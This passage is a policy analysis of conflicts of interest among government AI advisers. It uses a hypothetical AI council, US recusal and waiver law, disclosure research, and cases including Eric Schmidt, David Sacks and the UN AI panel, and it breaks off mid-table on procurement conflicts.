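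FDA drug committees are supposed to include a consumer representative, who speaks for the public, and usually a patient representative, who speaks for people with the disease. Kanter and Mankowitz checked whether these members were as independent as they looked. For everyone who served in either role at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, they searched online for advocacy groups in which the person was active in the year of the meeting. They then looked for drug company donations to those groups in the same year.

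At 38% of the meetings, at least one of the two representatives was active in a group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Among consumer representatives with an affiliation, 74% were founders, directors or board members of the group. At 89% of the meetings of the committee for nervous system drugs, a consumer representative had a tie to a group that drug companies funded.

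The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers assumed a group had no drug-company donors when they could not find its donor list. The study did not test whether the ties changed anyone's vote. A patient with a serious illness may want a new drug to be available regardless of who funds the patient group, and a group may take money from several companies without favoring any of them. But at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so one or two members can matter.

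The gap arose because the FDA's checks were designed for scientists. Its disclosure form has detailed questions about research contracts and shares, but covers other relationships in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form and doesn't mention advocacy groups. Some representatives may have told the agency about their ties privately, and others may not have realized that section applied to them.

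The invented council has the same problem. Seven of its twelve members have interests of their own: the chipmaker, the cloud provider, the model developer, the venture investor, the two academics and the civil-society member. A newspaper that counted job titles would classify only the first four as industry, so outsiders would appear to have a two-to-one majority.

Before appointing someone to balance the model developer's interests, officials should ask who funds the organization that the person works for or helps to run, and what those donors own. Asking what the donors own would reveal the civil-society member's conflict, since that member's group gets money from a foundation that holds shares in the developer. A person with such a tie may still be worth appointing, but the council needs someone else to balance the developer. Adding three members with no stake would bring the hypothetical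 council to 15 and reduce the interested members from 58% of the seats to 47%. Even then, the new members would help balance decisions about the program's size only if they were willing to argue for spending less.

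## Finding out and publishing what each adviser stands to gain

Officials can balance only the interests they know about. Usually, each adviser lists employers and investments on a form, but people leave out whatever they don't think of as an interest, as some patient representatives on FDA committees may have done. Officials can instead build a register of interests from the program's budget. For each budget line, they work out who would receive the money and check whether each recipient has a direct or indirect connection to a council member.

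### From the budget to the members

Line A of the invented program has $1,200m for computing capacity. Cloud providers would receive the money first but pass much of it on to chipmakers, builders and power companies, so officials should ask members about those businesses too. The questions need a limit, because almost anyone with a pension owns a small stake in a chipmaker, and one step beyond the first recipient is a reasonable one.

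Salaries and shares are the easiest interests to find, but members of the US president's science council also have less obvious ones. Marc Andreessen's venture firm has at least 125 AI investments, according to *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), a critical survey by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate power in government. Dell and Nvidia, whose chief executives both sit on the council, jointly won a 2025 contract for an Energy Department supercomputer. Jacob DeWitte's company, Oklo, develops small nuclear reactors and sells no AI, but he has credited AI's need for power with part of the company's success.

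University members need to answer the same questions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites an analysis in which a large majority of computer science professors had at some time taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

A register for the invented council might look like this, with invented amounts.

| Member | Path of the money | Line | What the organization could gain | What outsiders could find without a register |
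|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's executive | Salary, shares, and customers who would bid | A | $360m in chip sales | Employer, and perhaps large shareholdings |
| Cloud provider's executive | Salary, shares | A | $400m contract | Employer, and perhaps large shareholdings |
| Academic with credits | Free computing from the cloud provider | A | Credits worth $300,000 a year continue | Little, unless papers acknowledge the credits |
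| Model developer's executive | Salary, shares | B and C | $60m in grants, $20m for testing research | Employer |
| Venture investor | Fund's shares in 12 applicants | B | Part of $90m in grants | The fund's list of companies, if it publishes one |
| Civil-society member | Donations from a foundation that owns the developer's shares | B and C | $500,000 a year, half the group's income | The foundation's tax return, in some countries |
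| Academic with a safety laboratory | Grant application | C | $8m over four years | The grant, after the award |

The chipmaker's figure assumes that half of line A pays for chips and that the company sells 60% of them. None of these sums is the member's personal gain. If the fund owns 10% of the 12 start-ups and the grants raise their combined value by the full $90m, its shares gain $9m. If the partners keep 20% of that profit and the investor is one of three equal partners, the investor gets $600,000. Officials should record both the personal gain and the organization's gain, because an executive with few shares may still want to please an employer that stands to win $400m.

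They also should not rank the interests by size alone. The academic's credits are worth less than a thousandth of the cloud provider's possible contract, but a laboratory that runs all its experiments on those credits might have to close without them. A charity that gets half its income from one foundation might also have to close without that money.

Tracing the money one step further reveals an interest that the first description of the council left out. Start-ups would spend part of their grants on computing. If they spent a quarter, $150m of line B would go to cloud providers, so the cloud executive has an indirect interest in the grant budget as well as a direct one in line A.

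A budget also leaves out what a company wants from the government besides money. Rock-Torcivia (2026) points out in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* that Google is defending several federal competition cases and Meta faces regulatory proceedings. Leaders of both companies sit on the science council. The register therefore needs a column for regulatory business. It also needs a date for every entry, so that past interests stay visible. Patrick Pichette had left Cohere's board by the time the Canadian government invested in it, but a dated entry would show that he was a board member when he recommended that the government back the company.

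### What American advisers file, and who can read it

US law puts most outside advisers into one of two groups. A special government employee serves at most 130 days a year, gives their own judgment, and must obey the conflict-of-interest law that covers federal staff. A representative member speaks for an outside group, such as an industry or a union, is not bound by that law, and generally files no financial report.

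Special government employees report their finances on one of two forms. Senior officials file Form 278e, which gives the value of their investments in broad ranges and which anyone can ask to see. An adviser files it only after working more than 60 days in a year at a senior level of pay. Most advisers attend a few meetings a year, so they file Form 450, which the government keeps confidential. They name investments worth more than $1,000 but don't have to give their value, so a member with $1,500 of Nvidia shares would make the same entry as one with $15m, unless an ethics official asked for more.

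Neither form has a heading for computing credits that a company gives to a laboratory. Members list their posts at charities but not the charities' donors. So even the officials who read the forms would probably miss two of the invented council's seven conflicts, those of the academic with credits and the civil-society member.

The public sees much less. A federal database of advisory committees gives members' names and affiliations and usually their legal status, but reporters have to find the rest themselves. Public disclosure forms can reveal a great deal. The New York Times counted 708 investments in technology companies on David Sacks's form, but he filed it as a White House official, and few ordinary committee members have to publish anything similar.

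Keeping the forms private leaves the public dependent on an ethics office whose decisions it can't see. There is a reasonable argument for privacy, since someone who gives four unpaid days a year may refuse to let neighbors and competitors read a list of the family's investments. But people also leave things out when disclosure is voluntary. Casper and his co-authors found that a 2024 article on AI policy did not mention the for-profit ties of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research and later a member of Canada's task force. The others had co-founded AI or data companies. None of these jobs was secret, but readers had no reason to look them up. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name any.

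### Eric Schmidt and the $32 billion recommendation

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. He had also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. In its final report in March 2021, the commission urged the government to double its spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

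In October 2022, about 20 months later, the broadcaster CNBC and the technology site Protocol reported on Schmidt's investments while he was chairman. Senator Elizabeth Warren summarized the reports in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin on December 13 (Office of Senator Warren, 2022). According to Protocol, Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in AI companies. His venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force chose for contracts worth up to $950m, and Duality Technologies, which won work from the Pentagon's research agency while he chaired the commission. CNBC reported that he had also invested personally in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had told the government about Beacon, but the public did not connect the investment with his role as an adviser until the press reported it.

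Warren wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest", and by the definition used here he did, since he owned part of an industry whose public funding he was recommending. She did not establish that he broke the law or influenced a contract. Much of her letter consists of questions, including whether the Pentagon had known about Innovation Endeavors' holdings, waived any ethics rules for him, or told him to sell the Beacon stake or stay out of any discussion.

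Schmidt's spokesperson said at the time that he had complied with all the rules. The rules required him to report Beacon to the government, and Congress wanted people from the industry on the commission, which also included executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft. The contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the $950m was a ceiling that the Air Force also gave to dozens of other firms, which then competed for each job. The commission's $32 billion target was for research outside defense, so it would not have paid for Rebellion's work.

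Schmidt's sector-wide interest is harder to dismiss, because the commission influenced how much the government spent on AI. He said it had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and senators later added $75m to a defense bill to carry out its recommendations. He may well have given the same advice without owning any shares, since he had warned for years that China would overtake the United States in AI.

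In 2019 Schmidt's private foundation put $17m into an investment that the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts among his connections with Chinese AI. The group, a critic of large technology companies, presents this as contradicting his warning. But he may have kept his investments separate from his politics, which would be evidence against the idea that money shaped his advice.

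A public register would not have settled any of this, but it would have let members of Congress read the $32 billion recommendation next to a list of the chairman's holdings while they were still deciding on the money. Instead, outsiders had to reconstruct the list. *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a later Tech Transparency Project investigation of Schmidt's role in computer chip subsidies, drew on White House meeting records, lobbying reports, campaign finance data and documents from non-profits. Few people have time for that, and the results usually arrive after the vote. In her letter, Warren promoted her bill to make agencies post ethics and recusal information about advisory committee members.

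### The UN panel and its donors

Donors can create an interest that doesn't appear in a member's personal finances. This has been a concern for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The panel gives out no money, but it writes an annual assessment of what AI can do and what harm it may cause, which governments may use when they make policy.

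The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, and to keep doing so after appointment. No more than two members may share an affiliation. The Assembly also invited companies, foundations and governments to give the panel money and said that these contributions should be public, but it did not say that members' declarations should be.

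Some advisers' interests are plain from where they work. Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft are both members of the UN's independent panel on AI, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reported that Barral said in September 2026 that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Many scientists with no ties to Google would agree with her, but readers who know where she works can take that into account.

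Three days later, Ahmed reported that the panel had ties to people or bodies that had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. An acknowledged conflict does not mean that anyone slanted the panel's work. The UN's standing defense, given in its *FAQ*, is that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, which "helps to ensure" impartial advice. According to Kahl, who treats the panel as an example of good practice, officials also assessed the declarations of interest before nominating anyone and agreed on recusals where necessary.

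The Financial Times reported in 2025 that LawZero, the non-profit founded by the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, had received money from Jaan Tallinn, who led a large early investment in Anthropic, and from Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organization. It's hard to say which way such a tie would bias an adviser. Tallinn has funded research on the dangers of AI for many years, and a harsh assessment might hurt Anthropic or help it against less careful competitors. A register can record the tie without predicting its effect.

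The UN Scientific Panel on AI's preliminary report of July 2026 listed its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the report gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of interest from individual members. They saw no evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They noted that the European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. They wanted the UN to publish its panel members' declarations and appoint a committee with rules on recusal.

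Their article is a small example of how disclosure can work. They state that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and an editor's note adds that the site that published the article has received Omidyar money. Readers can then decide whether either fact matters. They also criticized the panel for relying heavily on AI developers' own tests of their systems, a problem that a register of members' interests would not solve.

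Britain has left a similar question open. Kahl reports that the Alignment Project awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months while Bengio sat on the program's advisory board. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, which is a safeguard. The government was also asked what interests board members had declared and who had stepped aside, but its published answer addressed neither point. The declarations may exist and be in order, but while they stay private, outsiders cannot tell whether the process is careful.

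### Does disclosure improve the advice?

Publishing advisers' interests lets other people check their advice. Many codes of conduct also assume that it makes the advice safer, because advisers will behave better and listeners will allow for the bias. The best-known test of that assumption did not support it.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had about 150 students play a guessing game. Estimators saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, guessed how much money it held, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators written suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed this second incentive to only some of the estimators.

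| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average guess by the estimator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16 | $14 | $2 |
| From high guesses, and the estimator did not know | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| From high guesses, and the estimator knew | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the suggestion less and guessed $6 below it instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the suggestion by $4, so these estimators still guessed higher than those who didn't know about it. They also earned less, while their advisers earned more.

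The researchers gave two explanations. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that exaggeration is fair once the listener has been warned. In a later study of house prices, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers again found that advice was more biased after disclosure. They also found that people considered biased advice more ethical when the listener knew about the conflict.

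*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports experiments in which advisers recommended one of two lotteries and received a reward if the listener chose the worse one. Listeners who heard about the reward trusted the recommendation less but followed it more often, because refusing felt like calling the adviser dishonest or denying the adviser the reward. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict, and when listeners could decide in private or change their minds later.

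Disclosure worked better in other experiments. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down so that they could say they had none, and their advice improved. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure could reduce bias where advisers had a strong professional norm of putting the client first. An academic on an AI council might likewise give up free credits before a public register opens, but a chipmaker's executive can't give up a conflict that comes with the job.

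There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Genevieve Pham-Kanter and two colleagues (2012) studied laws in Maine and West Virginia that made drug companies report their payments to doctors, and found little or no effect on which drugs doctors prescribed. Those laws were a weak test, because patients could not easily look up the payments.

The coin jar experiment shows that a warning alone is a poor defense against biased advice, but it isn't a case against disclosing conflicts. The students were strangers who met once, with no reputation to lose and no staff to check the jar, whereas officials can ask for invoices and demand a second estimate. The students also knew only which way the adviser leaned, while officials in Crawford and Sobel's model know exactly how large the bias is and allow for it correctly. A council learns about as much as the students did when a member opens a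 meeting by saying "I should mention that my company works in this area."

### Putting the register to use

The experiments suggest that a council's staff, rather than its members, should write the register entries and send them to everyone before a meeting, with amounts. Listeners then have time to think, and they don't feel they must respond politely to a member's personal disclosure. Members should also vote in private, or at least out of sight of the colleague whose interest is under discussion.

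Once the entries are organized by budget line, the secretary can compare them with the agenda. If the next item is a minimum size for data centers, the secretary can see which members depend on the cloud provider and ask them to step aside before anyone speaks. If the item is the size of the whole program, the secretary can invite someone who would lose from a larger program.

Outsiders can check this work without seeing everything officials collect. A public version could list each company, fund or donor, the budget lines it affects, and the amount in broad ranges, while officials keep exact holdings and family details private. The government should publish it before the council takes evidence and update it whenever a member changes jobs or investments. Then a competitor who knows that a fund has bought into a bidder, or a reporter who has read a foundation's tax return, can point out a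 missing entry while the council can still act on it.

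## Deciding who must step aside, and when a waiver is justified

When a register shows that a member has a stake in an agenda item, someone has to decide whether that member may take part. In the United States, section 208 of the criminal code covers some of these cases by barring federal employees, including temporary ones, from working on certain matters in which they have a financial interest. They must step aside (recuse themselves) unless an exemption applies or an official grants a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the interest.

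The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains the rule with dozens of examples. Employees may not participate "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that will have a direct and predictable effect on their finances or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner or employer. Giving advice counts as participation, and the size of the gain or loss does not matter. The rule seems to keep the cloud provider's executive out of any discussion of line A, but an adviser can fall outside it in several ways.

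### The US test, step by step

The test starts with the member's legal status. Section 208 covers special government employees but not representative members, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Appointment to Advisory Committee as “Representative” versus SGE* (2003) confirms. The distinction makes sense when the label fits the role, since everybody expects a union's representative to argue for the union. But a chipmaker's executive could serve under either label, and the officials who want the executive's advice usually choose which one applies. The executive could vote on the computing budget as a representative of the chip industry without breaking section 208, but might have to step aside as a special government employee.

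If section 208 covers the member, the next step is to decide whether the topic is a particular matter, meaning one that focuses on specific people or companies, or on "a discrete and identifiable class" of them. A regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a safety rule for all employers is not. Advice to the president on economic growth is not one either, because it concerns a large and diverse group of people. The most useful example for AI is health care reform. Section 208 doesn't cover work on a proposal for broad reform, but it does cover work on the part of the bill that limits drug prices, because that part focuses on drug companies.

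In an AI strategy, a plan to teach workers to use AI is probably broad policy, and a plan to buy $1,200m of computing capacity from a handful of companies is probably a particular matter. Whether the country should have a $2,000m AI program at all is harder to classify. Officials could argue that this question is too broad for section 208 because universities, start-ups, hospitals and the public would all benefit. If they are right, the law does not apply to the decision with the most money at stake.

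When the topic is a particular matter, an exemption may still apply. Under section 2640.203(g) of the regulations, a special government employee on an advisory committee may take part in a particular matter "of general applicability" if the conflict comes from the member's outside job. Such a matter affects a whole class, such as all chipmakers, and doesn't involve specific parties, as a contract does. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees* lists three limits:

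- The matter must not have a special or distinct effect on the member or the employer, beyond its effect on the class.
- The exemption does not cover shares in the employer.
- The member must be an actual employee, so some consultants do not qualify.

The regulations give an example of a "distinct effect" in which a professor on leave in a government job can't help design a grant program for research on jet propulsion. Any university may apply, but the professor is barred because their university is one of only two or three with the equipment to win. That example comes from a separate exemption for universities, but the wording is the same. A computing program that only two or three cloud providers could supply looks very similar.

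Small shareholdings have their own exemption. In the 2009 edition, a member could take part in a matter of general applicability while owning up to $25,000 of shares in any one affected company and $50,000 across all of them. When the matter involved specific parties, such as companies bidding for a contract, the limit for shares in those parties was $15,000. The exemption applies only to publicly traded shares, so it doesn't cover a venture investor whose fund owns part of a private start-up.

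If no exemption applies, the member needs a waiver or must step aside.

### Why a drug vote is stricter than a strategy

In one of the regulations' examples, a chemist works for a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine. The chemist may serve on a committee that recommends standards for all AIDS vaccine trials, because the employer is only one of many organizations the standards affect. If the committee were voting on the employer's vaccine, the chemist would have to step aside. Yet a lenient standard could be worth as much to the company as a favorable vote, since it might make the company's trials cheaper for years.

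Another example is closer to an AI council. An engineer works for a defense contractor and serves on a committee that develops ideas for the next generation of laser-guided missiles. The employer and several similar companies could build parts of the missiles. The engineer owns $20,000 of shares in the employer. Without those shares, the engineer could help decide what kind of missile the government should want.

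The table applies these rules to a company executive on a US advisory committee. The classifications are estimates, and an ethics official might disagree.

| Topic | Likely category | Executive with a salary only | Executive with $1m of the employer's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the country should invest more in technology | Broad policy | May take part | May take part |
| How much computing capacity to buy | Particular matter of general applicability | May take part if many suppliers could compete | Needs a waiver |
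| A minimum data center size that two firms can meet | Particular matter with a distinct effect | Needs a waiver | Needs a waiver |
| Which firm gets the contract | Particular matter with specific parties | Needs a waiver | Needs a waiver |

The law is strictest about giving one company an advantage over its rivals. The FDA voting studies give that focus some support, because they found the clearest bias among members tied only to the sponsor. The exemption is also practical, because most people who understand vaccine trials work for an organization that runs them. But the law does little about interests shared by a whole industry, and a national strategy mainly raises questions that involve such interests.

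### Who would step aside from the invented council

Suppose the invented council were a US advisory committee and all 12 members were special government employees. Without waivers, Section 208 would probably bar four of them from advising on the lines in which they have a stake: the executives of the chipmaker, the cloud provider and the model developer, who own shares in their companies, and the venture investor. The cloud provider expects to win $400m of the $1,200m in line A, so its executive would probably need a waiver to advise on that line even without the shares.

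The safety academic could probably vote on the size of line C. The laboratory hopes for $8m, or 4% of the line, which suggests that many others would benefit too. The law probably wouldn't require the academic with free computing credits to step aside either. In a similar example from the regulations, a researcher may help judge a company's heart device even though the company pays the researcher's university to help develop a kidney device, because the decision would not affect that contract. The civil-society member's group would gain only if the program raised the value of the developer's shares and the foundation then gave more. The regulations exclude effects that depend on speculative events.

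If the government appointed the four business members as representatives instead, section 208 would probably not require anyone to step aside, even though the same 12 people would be giving the same advice.

A council can adopt a stricter rule than the law. Suppose the invented council requires members to step aside from any budget line listed in their register entries, and sets a quorum of seven voting members. Each line has three members with an interest, so nine of the 12 can vote on it. If members with an interest in any line had to step aside from the whole program, only five could vote, two short of the quorum.

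Line-by-line recusal therefore looks like the sensible choice, although the number of members who must step aside depends on which indirect interests the register includes. If the council counted start-ups' spending on computing as an interest in line B, the chipmaker's executive, the cloud provider's executive and the academic with credits would also have to step aside from that line, leaving only six members.

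The council should also record each recusal in writing. US federal employees usually need only stay out of the matter and tell whoever assigned it to them, and a spoken notice is enough. The council's minutes should show which items each member stepped aside from and whether the member left the room.

### When one line can grow only if another shrinks

Line-by-line recusal works even less well when the total budget is fixed, because cutting one line can free money for another. The chipmaker's executive must stay out of votes on line A (computing) but may vote on line C (safety). Suppose a member proposes cutting line C by $140m, and the money goes to line A. Computing rises from $1,200m to $1,340m, and safety falls from 10% of the budget to 3%. If half of line A pays for chips and the company sells 60% of them, as assumed in the register, the chipmaker sells another $42m of chips.

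The rule also requires the three members with an interest in line C, who are the most likely to object, to step aside. In the table, the three members with an interest in line A are assumed to support the cut, and the three with an interest in line C are assumed to oppose it whenever they can vote. The other six members are the venture investor and the five members with no interests.

| Recusal rule | Members voting | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed from the other six |
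|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps aside | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Members with an interest in line C step aside | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Members with an interest in line A or line C step aside | 6, below the quorum | 4 | 4 |
| Members with any interest step aside | 5, below the quorum | 3 | 3 of the remaining five |

On this motion, line-by-line recusal is worse than no recusal, because it lets the cut pass with only two votes from members with no stake in either line, instead of four. If some of the money went to line B, the venture investor would gain too, and one vote from the five members without interests would be enough.

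A careful secretary would notice a motion that moved money into line A and ask the three members who would gain to leave. But a motion might only cut line C, without saying where the money should go. If the council later divided the $140m between lines A and B in proportion to their size, line A would get about $93m, and the chipmaker's sales would still rise by $28m.

If savings go back to the treasury, the executive gains nothing from cutting line C, so the problem disappears. The council's terms of reference should state where savings go.

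The US regulations give an example of the same link, involving bonuses. A senior tax official sits on a board that recommends bonuses for other senior officials. Those bonuses and the official's own come from one limited pool, so the board's recommendations affect the official's bonus. The regulations allow this, partly because board members do not decide their own bonuses and most of them must be career officials. That exemption applies to federal pay, so it would not cover a chipmaker's executive. If the council's total is fixed, an ethics official could reasonably treat a vote on line C as affecting line A.

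### Three remedies

Recusal from the whole program prevents these trades, but the hypothetical council would then need more members or a lower quorum. If the government appointed three more people with no stake in the program, eight members, one more than the quorum, could vote on everything. Lowering the quorum to five would be quicker, but then three people could decide how to divide $2,000m. Either way, the council would lose the help of the members who know the market best.

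The government could instead fix the split before the council meets and return any unspent money to the treasury. Line-by-line recusal would then work much better, because nobody could enlarge line A by cutting line C. But the council could not advise on the split, which may be its most important question. If chips turned out cheaper than expected, for example, it could not suggest moving the savings to safety testing. Officials might also have set the figures after private talks with the same companies.

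A fixed split would not remove every conflict either. The chipmaker's executive could vote for a condition that safety laboratories spend half of line C on new computers. On the same assumptions as before, the company would gain $30m in sales without any money moving to another budget line. The secretary therefore has to check each motion, not just the title of the budget line, against the register.

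The third remedy is to take evidence from the seven members with interests and leave the voting to the other five. The council would then need a separate quorum for these votes, perhaps four of the five.

The invented council would probably do best to let the five members without a stake settle the total and the split based on evidence. Once the split is fixed, the other members can vote on details in lines where they have no stake. The government would have to either accept a main recommendation from five people or appoint more people without a stake.

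### David Sacks's two waivers

A government that strongly wants a particular adviser can grant a waiver instead. David Sacks, co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. He was an unpaid special government employee and remained a partner in his firm. The exemption for outside jobs did not apply to him because he worked in the White House and not on an advisory committee.

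US regulations provide for two kinds of waiver. The first requires the official who appointed the adviser to decide that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the adviser's work. The second is only for members of advisory committees, and requires the official to certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. The official must issue either waiver in writing before the adviser acts.

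Sacks received the first kind. The Lever, which reviewed the memo of March 5, 2025, reported that his crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". He and Craft had sold more than $200m of crypto assets, including at least $85m of his own. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies were under 3.8% of his investment assets. Fortune (2025) reported that the largest, in BitGo, was about 2.5% of his total assets.

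A small percentage can still be a lot of money. *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?* (Shontell, 2025) estimated the adviser's net worth at $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth about that much, 3.8% of them would be about $76m. The regulations allow officials to compare a holding with the adviser's wealth, which is reasonable, because $76m probably matters less to a billionaire than to anyone else. But they also list the possible gain in dollars as a factor, which a percentage does not show.

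Sacks's second waiver covered AI. The White House posted it online on June 13, 2025, according to Axios (2025). *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* also dates it to June, but The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) puts both waivers in March. Sacks was selling his stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell more than 99% of the holdings that might raise a conflict.

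The Times counted 449 of the 708 technology investments he kept, directly or through Craft, as related to AI. The waiver classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies. The Times included companies that promote AI services on their websites, which many software companies now do, so 449 probably overstates how many had much to gain from AI policy. But 11 looks too low, since 41 of the companies have AI in their names. The waiver also said that many of the software companies were likely to use AI in the future.

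The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) credits Sacks as a co-author of the administration's AI plan, which called for faster data center permits. He also worked to remove limits on sales of American chips abroad. The regulations classify a rule on a very similar subject, exports of portable computers, as a particular matter of general applicability. Without a waiver or an exemption, an adviser who stood to gain from the chip rules would have had to step aside.

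Sacks denied any conflict, and his spokeswoman called the Times's account false. She said that none of his holdings had benefited from a deal he negotiated to sell 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, and that the job had cost him money. Shontell argued that having an adviser who understood the technology was probably worth the risk of his friends and firm benefiting. Sacks told her that Washington had too many think-tank intellectuals without a feel for how the industry works.

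He also said on his podcast that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflicts. That is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, which he would not have needed if he had none. According to the waiver, the White House consulted the office but made the final decision itself. Warren asked the office what it had recommended. In an NPR report, Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, said that both waivers lacked rigorous analysis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance.

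None of this shows that Sacks's investments changed his advice. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks's policies, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", which a better waiver would not have addressed.

### The 130-day limit and the reform bill

The 130-day limit on special government employees matters because, unlike ordinary federal employees, they may take a salary from a private firm for time they spend on government work. Any day they do more than trivial work counts toward the limit. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) released in September, eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had served. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on July 25.

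Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley, and the White House said it counted only the days on which he did government work. Half of a five-day week for 52 weeks is 130 days, exactly the limit, so he could have stayed within it only if he did almost no government work in the other half of each week. The White House had not published his day count when the members of Congress wrote, so outsiders could not check it.

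On March 26, 2026, Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. Mitchell (2026) added in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks had not served the 130 days consecutively. He then became co-chair of the president's science council. Because the council is an advisory committee, he could qualify there for the other kind of waiver, which is based on weighing the government's need for him against the conflict.

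Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had already proposed stricter rules in April 2025, mainly with Elon Musk in mind. Their bill, described by Senator Warren's office in *Warren, Stansbury, Democratic Leaders Introduce Bill to Rein in Musk* (2025), would require the Office of Government Ethics to agree to every conflict-of-interest waiver for a special government employee. Chairs and vice chairs of advisory committees would face a tougher test. The government would publish the waivers and a database of the days each person had served. The bill would also cover a wider range of conflicts involving outside employers, and so might apply to some of the broad advice that section 208 now leaves out.

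The bill had made no progress since its introduction, according to congress.wiki (2025). Congress Docket's *Special Government Employees Transparency Act of 2025* (2025) shows that another Senate bill to enforce the 130-day limit had also stalled. Requiring the ethics office's consent would be a stronger check than requiring consultation, but only if the office is independent of the president. Trump had fired its director a month before Sacks received his crypto waiver.

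### Signs of a weak waiver

A waiver can meet the legal requirements and still explain very little. The US regulations do not require much detail about the adviser's duties, and a single waiver can cover all of them. Someone who reads a waiver should be suspicious if:

- it covers a whole industry, with no list of tasks or decisions;
- it gives the adviser's holdings as percentages of their wealth, with no dollar amounts and no estimate of what they could gain;
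- it puts companies into categories that hide their connection to the subject;
- it says the adviser is selling investments but gives no deadline;
- it relies on the adviser's good character, which the regulations reject as a reason;
- it claims that nobody else has the necessary knowledge but doesn't say whom officials asked;
- it leaves out the ethics office's recommendation;
- it sets no limits on voting and has no end date, or the public sees it only after the adviser has done the work.

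Officials may have a good reason to keep exact holdings private, and they can give broad ranges instead. An unlimited waiver for an entire industry is harder to defend, because it lets the adviser work on the decisions that would benefit them most.

A waiver for the safety academic on the invented council might be justified if the academic's team were the only one in the country that had tested AI models for a certain kind of failure, and the council needed to know what such tests can detect. The waiver could let the academic advise on testing methods at two meetings, but not on the size of line C or who may apply for its money. It would state that the laboratory hopes to win $8m, name the other experts officials approached, and expire after the second meeting. The government would publish it before the first meeting.

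The cloud provider's executive would have a much weaker case for a waiver. The council can ask several competitors what computing capacity costs, and a possible $400m contract is clearly large enough to matter.

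## Keeping advisers who shaped a program from winning its money

Recusal and waivers control what an adviser does inside a council, but they don't stop the adviser's employer from bidding after the council has reported. Purchasing law has a rule for a similar situation, in which a company writes the requirements for a contract and then tries to win that contract.

### Three conflicts in US purchasing law

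US agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its *Subpart 9.5* covers organizational conflicts of interest, which are those of a company or non-profit rather than a person. Lawyers sort them into three kinds, though the subpart doesn't use the names. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains that the categories grew out of case law, and the US Defense Department has traced them to a 1995 ruling on a dispute over health plans.

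| Conflict | How it arises | Example in the subpart | Equivalent on the invented council |
|---|---|---|---|
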